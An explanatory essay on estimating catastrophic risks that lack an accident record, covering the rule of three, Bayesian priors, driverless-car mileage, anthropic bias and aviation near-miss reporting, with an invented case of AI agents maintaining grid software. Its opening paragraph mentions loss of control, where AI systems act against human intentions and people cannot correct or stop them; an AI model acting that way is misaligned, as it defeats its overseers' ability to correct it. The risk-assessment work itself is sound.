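# How to assess a catastrophic risk that has never happened

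## Two ways of learning about danger, and the example used here

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could do and how likely that harm is. For most activities, it starts with records of past harm. Insurers price car insurance using earlier claims, and surgeons judge the danger of an operation from what happened to earlier patients. Some of the largest risks have no such record. No nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, yet engineers must still decide whether the weapons are safe enough to store and move. Advanced artificial intelligence now poses the same problem. One outcome that worries researchers is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

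The EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers signed at the Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk from the most advanced AI systems, but they largely leave the methods open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The code of practice that accompanies the EU Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term. Older industries faced the same problem earlier and developed most of the available methods.

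### Waiting for the accident, or working it out beforehand

Before the 1940s engineers learned about danger largely by trial and error. They dealt with the obvious hazards in the design, put the machine into use and corrected whatever else went wrong. In aviation this became known as fly-fix-fly, and according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* it worked best with low, slow aircraft. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes the full cycle. Investigators reconstruct the causes of a crash, engineers act to prevent another crash from the same causes, and the remedy eventually enters standards and regulations. This reduces repeat accidents but offers much less protection against accidents with new causes. It also requires accidents to learn from. The US Air Force had many of these between 1952 and 1966, when it lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people died in them.

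Ballistic missiles showed the limits of fly-fix-fly. To save time, the Air Force built its early missiles and their silos while it was still testing the missiles and training the crews. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during operational testing. Investigators found faults so expensive to correct that the Air Force retired the whole system after less than two years, though it had planned to use it for at least ten. The US Department of Defense judged fly-fix-fly unacceptable for nuclear weapons and turned to System Safety, in which engineers start at the earliest design stage, look for states of the system that could lead to a loss, and try to remove or control them before the first loss. From 1966 the department required a System Safety programme on all its development and modification contracts.

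The handling of nuclear bombs illustrates this second tradition, because designers developed its safety principles without an accidental nuclear explosion to learn from. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* credits the prevention of accidental detonation to simple mechanical systems and the three principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, the designers keep stray electricity away from the detonators, choose an arming signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate, and make vital parts fail early in a fire or crash.

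Which tradition suits a danger depends on how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, sorted hazards this way. Injuries at work are so frequent that a company can count them and see whether its precautions help. Air crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are rarer, and safety there has improved mainly through redesign after the latest major accident. Nuclear reactor meltdowns must be so rare that past accidents cannot guide the design, so engineers have to use a model to predict how an accident would unfold. Observation still helps, because a full-scale accident requires all of a reactor's protective systems to fail together, and operators can measure how often each one fails even if they never see them all fail at once.

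Leveson would object to separating the two ways of learning too sharply. She knows of no industry that depends on investigation alone, and she attributes aviation's low accident rate to many things besides the study of crashes, including the search for possible failures in each new design before it carries passengers. Nuclear plants also report incidents and investigate accidents in depth. Rasmussen's scheme still holds if it is read as a claim about which kind of evidence an industry relies on most, and an industry has to rely more on analysis when the catastrophe has no precedent.

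### Terms

Risk analysts have not settled on a shared vocabulary. *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a talk in which the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that the young Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and asked each author to explain his own usage. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) still consider agreement on one set of definitions unrealistic, and their *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* lists seven for "risk" alone. An icy front step is enough to illustrate the ordinary meanings.

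The British product-safety regulator OPSS defines a *hazard* as "a potential source of harm". Here, the hazard is the ice. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs, such as the chance that a visitor slips today. *Severity* is the size of the harm, anything from a bruise to a broken hip. *Risk* combines likelihood with severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces a more exact definition to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and John Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Under this definition, a slip that causes a bruise and a slip that breaks a hip are two scenarios, each with its own likelihood.

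Keeping scenarios separate is important for catastrophes because averaging over all outcomes can make a small chance of ruin look like a steady series of minor losses. Touzet and colleagues also warn against treating an AI system's abilities as if they were the risk. A test score for hacking skill is at best a proxy for the hazard, just as the thickness of ice doesn't measure how many people break a hip.

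Aven and colleagues use *exposure* to mean being subject to a source of risk, such as asbestos. People who count accidents need it to mean a quantity, the amount of operation over which accidents could have occurred. Airlines can count flights, and nuclear regulators count reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). For the step, the unit is a crossing. A single fall this winter indicates a much higher risk per crossing if ten people crossed the ice than if ten thousand did.

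An *incident* is an event that causes harm or could have caused it. This definition follows the workplace standard ISO 45001, which, according to the European safety encyclopedia OSHwiki, calls an incident with injury an accident and one without injury a near miss. If a visitor falls and breaks a wrist, that is an accident. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a visitor slipping badly but catching the rail. An *incident record* documents a technology's accidents and near misses in enough detail to count and compare them.

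Other organizations define these categories differently, which changes how many events fall into each. The Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a British workbook for employers, reserves "incident" for cases without injury and includes dangerous conditions, so the ice would count before anyone stepped on it. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* instead uses "AI incident" for events that involve actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential dangers. An assessor who compares two databases has to check which events each one includes before interpreting the totals.

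A *reference class* is the set of past cases that an assessor considers similar enough to the present one to use for calculating a frequency. Suppose an 80-year-old neighbour asks how likely a fall on the step is. The assessor could use last winter's falls on the same step, by visitors of all ages, or falls on icy steps across the town by elderly people like the neighbour. The two sets would give different figures, and no formula determines which to use, so the assessor has to choose one and defend the choice.

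### Why the record may be empty

An assessor who finds no accidents needs to know why, because the possible explanations call for different work.

If the count is zero because the event is rare, the count is accurate, and its value as evidence depends on how much exposure it covers. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, observes that people often take a run without losses as a sign of falling risk when only their perception has changed, and that the resulting confidence can lead them to behave less safely. Rasmussen describes how this can go unnoticed in a system with several layers of protection. A breach of one layer has no immediate visible effect, so cost-cutting can weaken the layers while the accident count stays at zero. The assessor should therefore inspect the safeguards as well as the count.

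With a new technology, there has been little time for anything to go wrong, so the assessor has to use evidence from older technologies that might serve as a reference class and from trials that do not endanger the public, such as aviation's tests with test pilots and wind tunnels. The assessor can also use expert judgement, which OPSS accepts where data are scarce or absent if the expert gives reasons and states how uncertain the estimate is. Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI, along with outside researchers' limited access to the systems and the difficulty of interpreting how they work.

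Sometimes the events did happen and nobody reported them. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledges that fear of litigation can make employers prefer not to investigate. It also gives the example of a worker who releases boiling water by turning the wrong valve. The worker may readily explain that all the valves look alike, but if the water scalded a colleague, the same worker may claim not to know how it happened. Before treating silence as evidence, the assessor should ask who would have noticed an event, who had a duty to report it and how reporting it could have hurt them. The aviation industry has built reporting systems around such questions, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine how the United States might do the same for AI.

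A long record may also describe a system no longer in use. Leveson writes that until the Second World War, chemical plants were small and the industry developed slowly enough for companies to learn by experience, but that size, complexity and new technology then grew so fast that companies had less opportunity to learn this way. Commercial aviation's record has stayed relevant partly because its designs change slowly. Rules lag further behind than experience does. Rasmussen notes that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law, and cites an estimate that American regulators take six to ten years to develop adequate detailed requirements. The assessor needs to find out how much of the exposure comes from the present version of the system, and to set a date for repeating the assessment.

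The hardest case to assess is a first event from which nobody could recover. When a danger is only rare or new, assessors can, at least in principle, wait for evidence to accumulate with exposure. They cannot do that here, because nobody could use what the accident revealed. They have to rely on evidence about the system's parts, events that went partway to catastrophe, and reasoning about the rest. Any decision to prevent the catastrophe has to come before direct proof that it can happen. Jackson and colleagues place much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk in this category, where the possible harm is irreversible and there is little precedent.

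### From an empty record to a decision

The work divides into eight steps.

1. Read the empty record: establish what zero accidents over the known exposure can rule out.
2. Collect near misses, and with them *precursors*, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe.
3. Write scenarios, meaning specific ways in which the catastrophe could come about.
4. Calculate the chance of each chain of failures, using methods that nuclear engineers developed for reactors.
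5. Elicit judgements from specialists, by a structured procedure, for the numbers that no data can supply.
6. Check the result, including the possibility that the assessment itself is wrong.
7. Decide whether to act and when, a matter of dispute if no clear alarm will sound in time.
8. Justify the decision to the people who will bear its cost.

The scenarios come before the calculation because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, estimates cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk without them. The estimates are still needed to weigh a precaution against its cost. In practice the order is looser, since a near miss discovered late can reveal a scenario that nobody had written, and the assessor then has to calculate again.

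### The running example

In this invented example, a regulator must judge the risk that AI agents will cause a multi-day regional blackout, which would cost $50 billion. AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. They have maintained software at 200 electricity utilities for two years, which amounts to 400 utility-years of exposure, and none has caused such a blackout.

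The hazard is the agents' ability to alter software on which the power supply depends. The regulator knows the severity and the exposure but not the likelihood. If an agent installed a faulty update that could have cut off a region, and an engineer reversed it before any customer lost power, that would be a near miss. The blackout itself would count as an AI incident even if nobody were hurt, because the OECD definition, quoted by the research blog beSpacific, includes disruption of critical infrastructure. A reference class is harder to find, because past blackouts from all causes would include those caused by storms and fallen trees, while software faults from before the agents arrived would leave out whatever is new about the agents.

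The empty record has several possible explanations. Blackouts on this scale may be rare no matter who maintains the software, and the agents have been in use for only two years. Utilities may have fixed an agent's mistakes without telling anyone. The suppliers may have changed the AI models inside the agents during that time, in which case some of the 400 utility-years come from systems no longer in use. Only the explanation based on unrecoverable events fits badly, because a region would get its power back, at enormous cost, and investigators could study what had happened. The worst forms of loss of control might leave nobody able to investigate, so the regulator's problem is the easier of the two.

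## What a record of zero accidents can prove

The regulator in the running example has a record of 400 utility-years without a blackout. Dividing zero by 400 gives a rate of zero, which isn't a useful estimate because an event that hasn't happened yet may still be possible. But the record does rule out some rates. If AI agents caused a blackout at one utility in ten each year, we would expect about 40 blackouts in 400 utility-years, and a record of none would be very unlikely. The same reasoning applies to lower rates, but the evidence against them weakens as the rate falls. A short formula shows at what point the record can no longer rule out a rate.

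### The rule of three

Suppose that every unit of exposure carries the same small chance p of the event, and that what happens in one unit does not affect the others. The chance of getting through one unit safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n units is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

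n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If no events occur in n units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

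For the utilities, the bound is 3/400, or 0.0075 blackouts per utility-year, which comes to 1.5 blackouts a year across all 200. At that rate, we would expect three blackouts in two years, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. The clean record is therefore just compatible with a rate that would be ruinous if each blackout cost $50 billion.

The bound is the highest rate that the record does not exclude, rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. If the rate were above 0.0075, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.0075.

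The derivation also assumes that the utilities fail independently. If they all run agents built on the same AI model, one bad update could reach many of them in the same week. The figure of 1.5 a year still holds, because it follows directly from two years in which the whole fleet had no blackout. But observing ten times as many utilities would provide hardly any more evidence about a fault they all share, even though it would provide ten times as much about faults that strike one utility at a time.

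### Adding what the assessor already believed

A regulator weighing a precaution against its cost needs a best estimate of the accident rate as well as a bound. Bayesian statistics supplies that estimate, but the analyst must first write down a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the record. The analyst then updates the prior with the data to get a *posterior*.

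For events that occur at a steady rate, the usual prior is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. This is roughly like assuming that *a* events had already occurred in *b* units of exposure. After *x* events in a further *t* units, the posterior mean is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). When *x* is zero and *b* is negligible, this reduces to *a*/*t*, where *a* is a number the analyst chose.

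Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the estimate use priors meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and gives the utilities a mean rate of 1/400, or 0.0025. The Jeffreys prior, which follows from a rule designed to give consistent answers however the analyst expresses the rate, has a = 0.5 and gives 0.00125. For the whole fleet, the uniform prior implies a blackout every two years and the Jeffreys prior one every four. This factor of two would shrink to a difference of about 2% if there had been 20 blackouts, but a record with none gives no reason to prefer either prior. A third candidate sets both parameters to zero so that only the data affect the estimate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this prior can't be used for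 prediction when there have been no failures, because the posterior is then not a proper probability distribution.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that so-called noninformative priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero. In its example, a standard contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. The usual noninformative priors for a proportion are stranger still, since they give even odds that the agent harms more than half of all patients. The paper instead starts from the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent is less than five times as dangerous. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is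 0.11%.

Estimates of reactor risk are also sensitive to the choice of prior. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) applied several ignorance priors to 3,839 American reactor-years without a large early release of radioactivity. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of about 1.3 releases per 10,000 reactor-years, while a variant centred on earlier risk studies gives a figure about 14 times lower. Siu and colleagues caution that a real decision would need a prior based on knowledge of reactors.

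An informative prior is the better choice when the knowledge behind it is real, but it can also assume the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They find that someone who concludes it has an even chance of lasting a million hours must already have thought the chance was close to even, so the 1,000 hours contributed almost nothing. With the uniform prior, they find a 50:50 chance that a system will run failure-free for as long again as it already has. For the utilities, that means an even chance of a blackout in the next two years.

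Geer (2015), writing about computer security, imagines a member of the public telling the experts that if a digital catastrophe were all that likely, "it would have happened by now". By these formulas, this familiar complaint is partly right, because each quiet year lowers the estimate. But the estimate falls only in inverse proportion to total exposure, so this fleet needs two more quiet years to halve it, then four more to halve it again.

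An upper bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which depended on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the rule-of-three upper bound for the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on medical advice and got 5.3%, about three times as high. An assessor who uses a bound in a further calculation therefore has to check which direction is cautious. Even when the direction is right, combining several such bounds produces more pessimism than the 5% level suggests, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

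### How much exposure high reliability takes

The rule of three also gives the exposure needed to support a claim. To show that the agents cause fewer than one blackout per 100,000 utility-years, the regulator would need 300,000 utility-years without one, which would take this fleet 1,500 years.

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers took over the controls of airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and equipment costs rarely allowed more than ten copies.

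Programs usually improve as engineers remove bugs, so Butler and Finelli also tested whether this trend could replace the missing test time. They took data from six experimental programs, fitted a curve to the falling failure rate and extended it to the required level. For one program the curve reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken 340,000 years of testing. The best of the six would have needed 45,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

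They did find an exception for systems that receive an input only once a day. If testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. AI agents that maintain utility software may be closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a simulated grid could put them through years of updates in a short time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but point out that confidence now depends on whether the test set-up is realistic and recognises a wrong answer.

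Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers other evidence an engineer might add to a long failure-free test, such as good development practice and success with similar products. This evidence justifies more confidence, but not dramatically more. The civil aviation standard of the time dealt with the difficulty by specifying good practice instead of setting a numerical requirement for software errors. They thought this fell well short of the assurance that airliners needed, and preferred to design the surrounding system so that safety didn't depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance did this by not letting designers claim that safety-critical software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 each time a plant called on it. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection.

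Readers have since treated such figures as universal limits, but the 2011 paper rejects that reading. An assessor can show more for some systems than for others, because some kinds of proof work for a protection device with a few lines of code but not for air traffic control. The regulator's 1,500 years is therefore a limit on what waiting can prove, and other evidence may still lower the estimate.

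### What 270 million driverless miles can settle

Driverless cars are the best-documented modern case because they have now driven some of the miles needed to test their safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to travel to show how safe they are compared with American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

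| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

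The first row again uses the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety, in terms of deaths or injuries, by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had since covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. This does not refute the RAND report, because Waymo gathered most of the evidence by carrying passengers, too late for it to justify releasing the cars. But the evidence is now very strong for several outcomes. The cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less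 frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had about 58, and luck cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

Waymo's cars had no crashes this severe in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and the company's tables list a 100% reduction for both cities. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and average drivers would cover that distance without one roughly 15% of the time. A record of zero is meaningful evidence only when the comparison rate predicts at least three events.

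Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Its main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the national rate human drivers would have only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of RAND's smallest requirement, and measuring a death rate with any precision would take billions of miles. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison does not apply to them. Results vary by place and measure, too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

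Exposure to a failure of the whole fleet should be measured in years, not miles, and the fleet has existed for only a few years. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a danger that driverless cars might add, and an attack on software that every car shares could cause hundreds of crashes in an hour. For this risk, Waymo is in much the same position as the regulator with the utilities.

### A system that changes

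All of these calculations treat the exposure as if it came from one system. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing its software in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The 271 million miles are relevant to how that car would perform in a Denver winter, but none of them were driven in that car under those conditions.

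An old record understates the safety of a new version only if the changes made the system safer. Engineers often assume that changes only help, which can be reasonable for hardware with simple, well-understood parts. For large programs, Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that reliability eventually stops improving, because each fix becomes as likely to introduce a fault as to remove one. Suppose the utilities' suppliers replaced the underlying AI model six months ago. Only 100 of the 400 utility-years then belong to the present system, and the upper bound rises from 0.0075 to 0.03. The regulator can still use the other 300 in choosing the prior if it can explain why the new model should behave like the old one.

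### Losses with a heavy tail

A record of many small accidents can be as misleading as a record of none. Adult heights cluster around an average, so measuring a thousand people gives a good idea of the tallest person one is likely to meet. But many kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, meaning that events far larger than any on record remain a real possibility and can account for much of the total harm.

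A common model is the power law, in which the share of losses larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Take 1,000 losses of more than $1 million each. If α is 1, about one of them should exceed $1 billion. If α is 1.5, the expected number is 0.03, and if α is 2, it is 0.001. A modest difference in α can therefore change the forecast for the largest losses a thousandfold. A long record can establish α for the losses it contains, but it cannot show that the same α holds for losses a thousand times larger, which may arise through quite different mechanisms. The average of past losses is also unreliable, because most samples miss the rare, very large losses that make up much of the true average.

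In 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Such minor collisions are good evidence about parking and slow traffic, but not about fatal crashes. Likewise, the utilities could learn little about multi-day regional blackouts from a long list of brief local outages caused by agents, unless engineers could show that large blackouts start the same way as small outages.

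### Records that only survivors can read

Nobody can find human extinction in humanity's past, however likely it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the geological record therefore makes some natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, look rarer than they are.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 planets with intelligent life and kills everyone on 45 of those 50. That leaves 55 planets with anyone to study the past, and only five of them have traces of the catastrophe. The survivors would put its frequency at 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The more lethal the catastrophe, the larger the error. If it always kills everyone, no surviving planet has any trace of it, however high the risk.

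The main objection is that this count, though correct, does not bias a properly made estimate, because being alive is evidence too. If the catastrophe were common and deadly, observers would probably not be here to look. The chance of both surviving and finding a clean record is the chance that the catastrophe did not strike, which is 50% in the example however deadly it is. On this view, a clean record is as much evidence of low risk as it would be for any other accident.

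The disagreement is over whether to take survival for granted before looking at the record. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad suggests that an assessor should not, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. In the story, fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner. He could not have observed being dead, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The objection is therefore the stronger position, though it restores only the ordinary value of a clean record, with the limits already described. For some hazards, an assessor can avoid the dispute by using a record that does not depend on anyone's survival. The craters on the Moon, for example, would be there even if an asteroid had wiped out life on Earth.

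Everyday records can omit the worst cases in a similar way. A utility that had a bad scare with its agents may have stopped using them, and if the supplier lists only current customers, that utility won't be among the 200. The regulator should ask for former customers' records.

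## Collecting near misses and partial accidents

The regulator's clean record is still consistent with a blackout rate as high as 0.0075 per utility-year, and waiting will lower that bound only slowly. Faulty updates that an engineer catches in time should be more common than blackouts, so they can provide evidence sooner. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses, and the American nuclear regulator has a procedure for estimating probabilities from them.

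### How aviation hears about its mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

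The accident investigation revealed the earlier near miss. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, so it can criticise the FAA when the FAA's rules or staff contributed to a crash. The board doesn't assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, as its *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains. Its investigations lead to safety recommendations, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. It issued 131 new recommendations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

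After the Dulles crash, the FAA wanted to learn about mistakes before they killed people, but pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in a flight.

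NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what reporters get in return. If the FAA later finds that a reporter broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or a suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years;
- the reporter sent the report within ten days.

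The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved. Because the waiver excludes accidents, it mainly encourages people to report events that ended safely.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the names, returns the identifying strip to the reporter as proof of submission and destroys the original. When a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can correct it. In 2023, for example, they warned the FAA that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

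NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received only 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers. These totals depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report, as well as on how often things go wrong. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Controllers used to send about 1% of the reports, but their share rose to about 10% after they got a protected reporting programme of their own, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group. The increase probably reflects greater willingness to report, since controllers are unlikely to have suddenly made ten times as many mistakes.

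People report only what they notice, so airlines also analyse recordings from routine flights. More than 250 organizations, including 45 airlines, pool such recordings with voluntary reports and radar tracks in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. A contractor removes identifying details and combines the data. Each airline can then compare itself with the others.

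### What the method has achieved, and what it needs

Flying has become far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Not all of this 39-fold improvement is due to the reporting system, since engines, navigation and training improved too.

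Yearly figures are much less steady. AIN (2026) reported that airliners had 101 accidents of all kinds in 2025, down from 140 in 2024. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal accidents, down from 15 the year before, but deaths rose from 271 to 453. With so few fatal accidents, one or two large ones can determine the year's death toll.

Learning from near misses worked in aviation under four favourable conditions. Airlines fly so often that an unlikely combination of errors soon recurs. Their aircraft and procedures are similar enough that one crew can learn from another's mistake, as could have happened after the near miss at Dulles. Crews survive most errors and can describe them, and the reporting rules protect people who do. A new technology may lack all four conditions, and databases of AI incidents cover products that differ far more than two airliners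 do. The utilities in the running example have similar agents and survivable errors, but only 400 utility-years of exposure and, so far, no protection for an engineer who reports a bad update.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Evidence collected in aviation can also go unused. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

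The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the Potomac with a 200-foot ceiling for helicopters. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. Even over the riverbank, a helicopter at the ceiling would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath, and the gap shrank towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Safety depended on visual separation, in which the helicopter crew tells the controller that they can see the jet and then keeps clear of it. This crew said twice that they could see the jet, but the investigators concluded that the crew never knew a collision was coming.

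The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that Reagan National Airport handled 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The count of 15,214 overstates the danger, because radar doesn't record whether a helicopter crew had the jet in sight and was keeping clear as agreed. But the 85 closest encounters still amount to about 26 a year at one airport.

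In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress why the board thought this had not led to action. Nobody was counting close encounters, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". It used one of its main radar archives mostly to study efficiency. Its automated system for identifying risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area in three years. The staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

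The alarms that airlines did track made the airport look safer than it was. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first warns the pilots of nearby traffic, then instructs them to climb or descend if the danger grows. It does not give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, so the encounters closest to the runway never produced one. The area around the airport had 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. That placed the airport 114th of 257, so anyone using this measure to look for danger would have examined other airports first. The traffic warnings continued at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save them for later analysis.

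The evidence was also scattered among organizations that did not share it. The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Its pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area. Yet the FAA found from radar tracks that 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the height limit at some point on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could study its own crews' alarms but not the FAA's radar data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, though one that found out changed its procedures.

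Some of this secrecy comes from the protections that encourage people to report. Airlines share their data on condition that outsiders see very little of it. Even the NTSB gets only summaries, and only with the ASIAS board's approval. An industry that copies aviation's confidentiality also needs someone with access to all the data and a duty to look for patterns.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers from the airport tower proposed moving Route 4 or eliminating the stretch beside the airport. The group made more proposals in later years, and its members recalled that the FAA did not explain why it didn't adopt them. They also asked the FAA to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because its charting rules used that term for movements on the ground. Meanwhile, controllers kept heavy traffic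 moving with a habit they called "make it work", and each uneventful night made them more confident in visual separation. Some FAA employees told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one would not talk until her retirement was final.

The pattern is easier to see after the crash than it was before. Airline pilots filed 16,116 reports about this airport through their companies' programmes between February 2020 and October 2024, and only 85 of them, about one in 190, described close calls with helicopters. An analyst who didn't know what to look for could easily have missed them. But the controllers had already identified the place and proposed a remedy, so the difficulty of spotting the pattern doesn't excuse the managers who turned them down.

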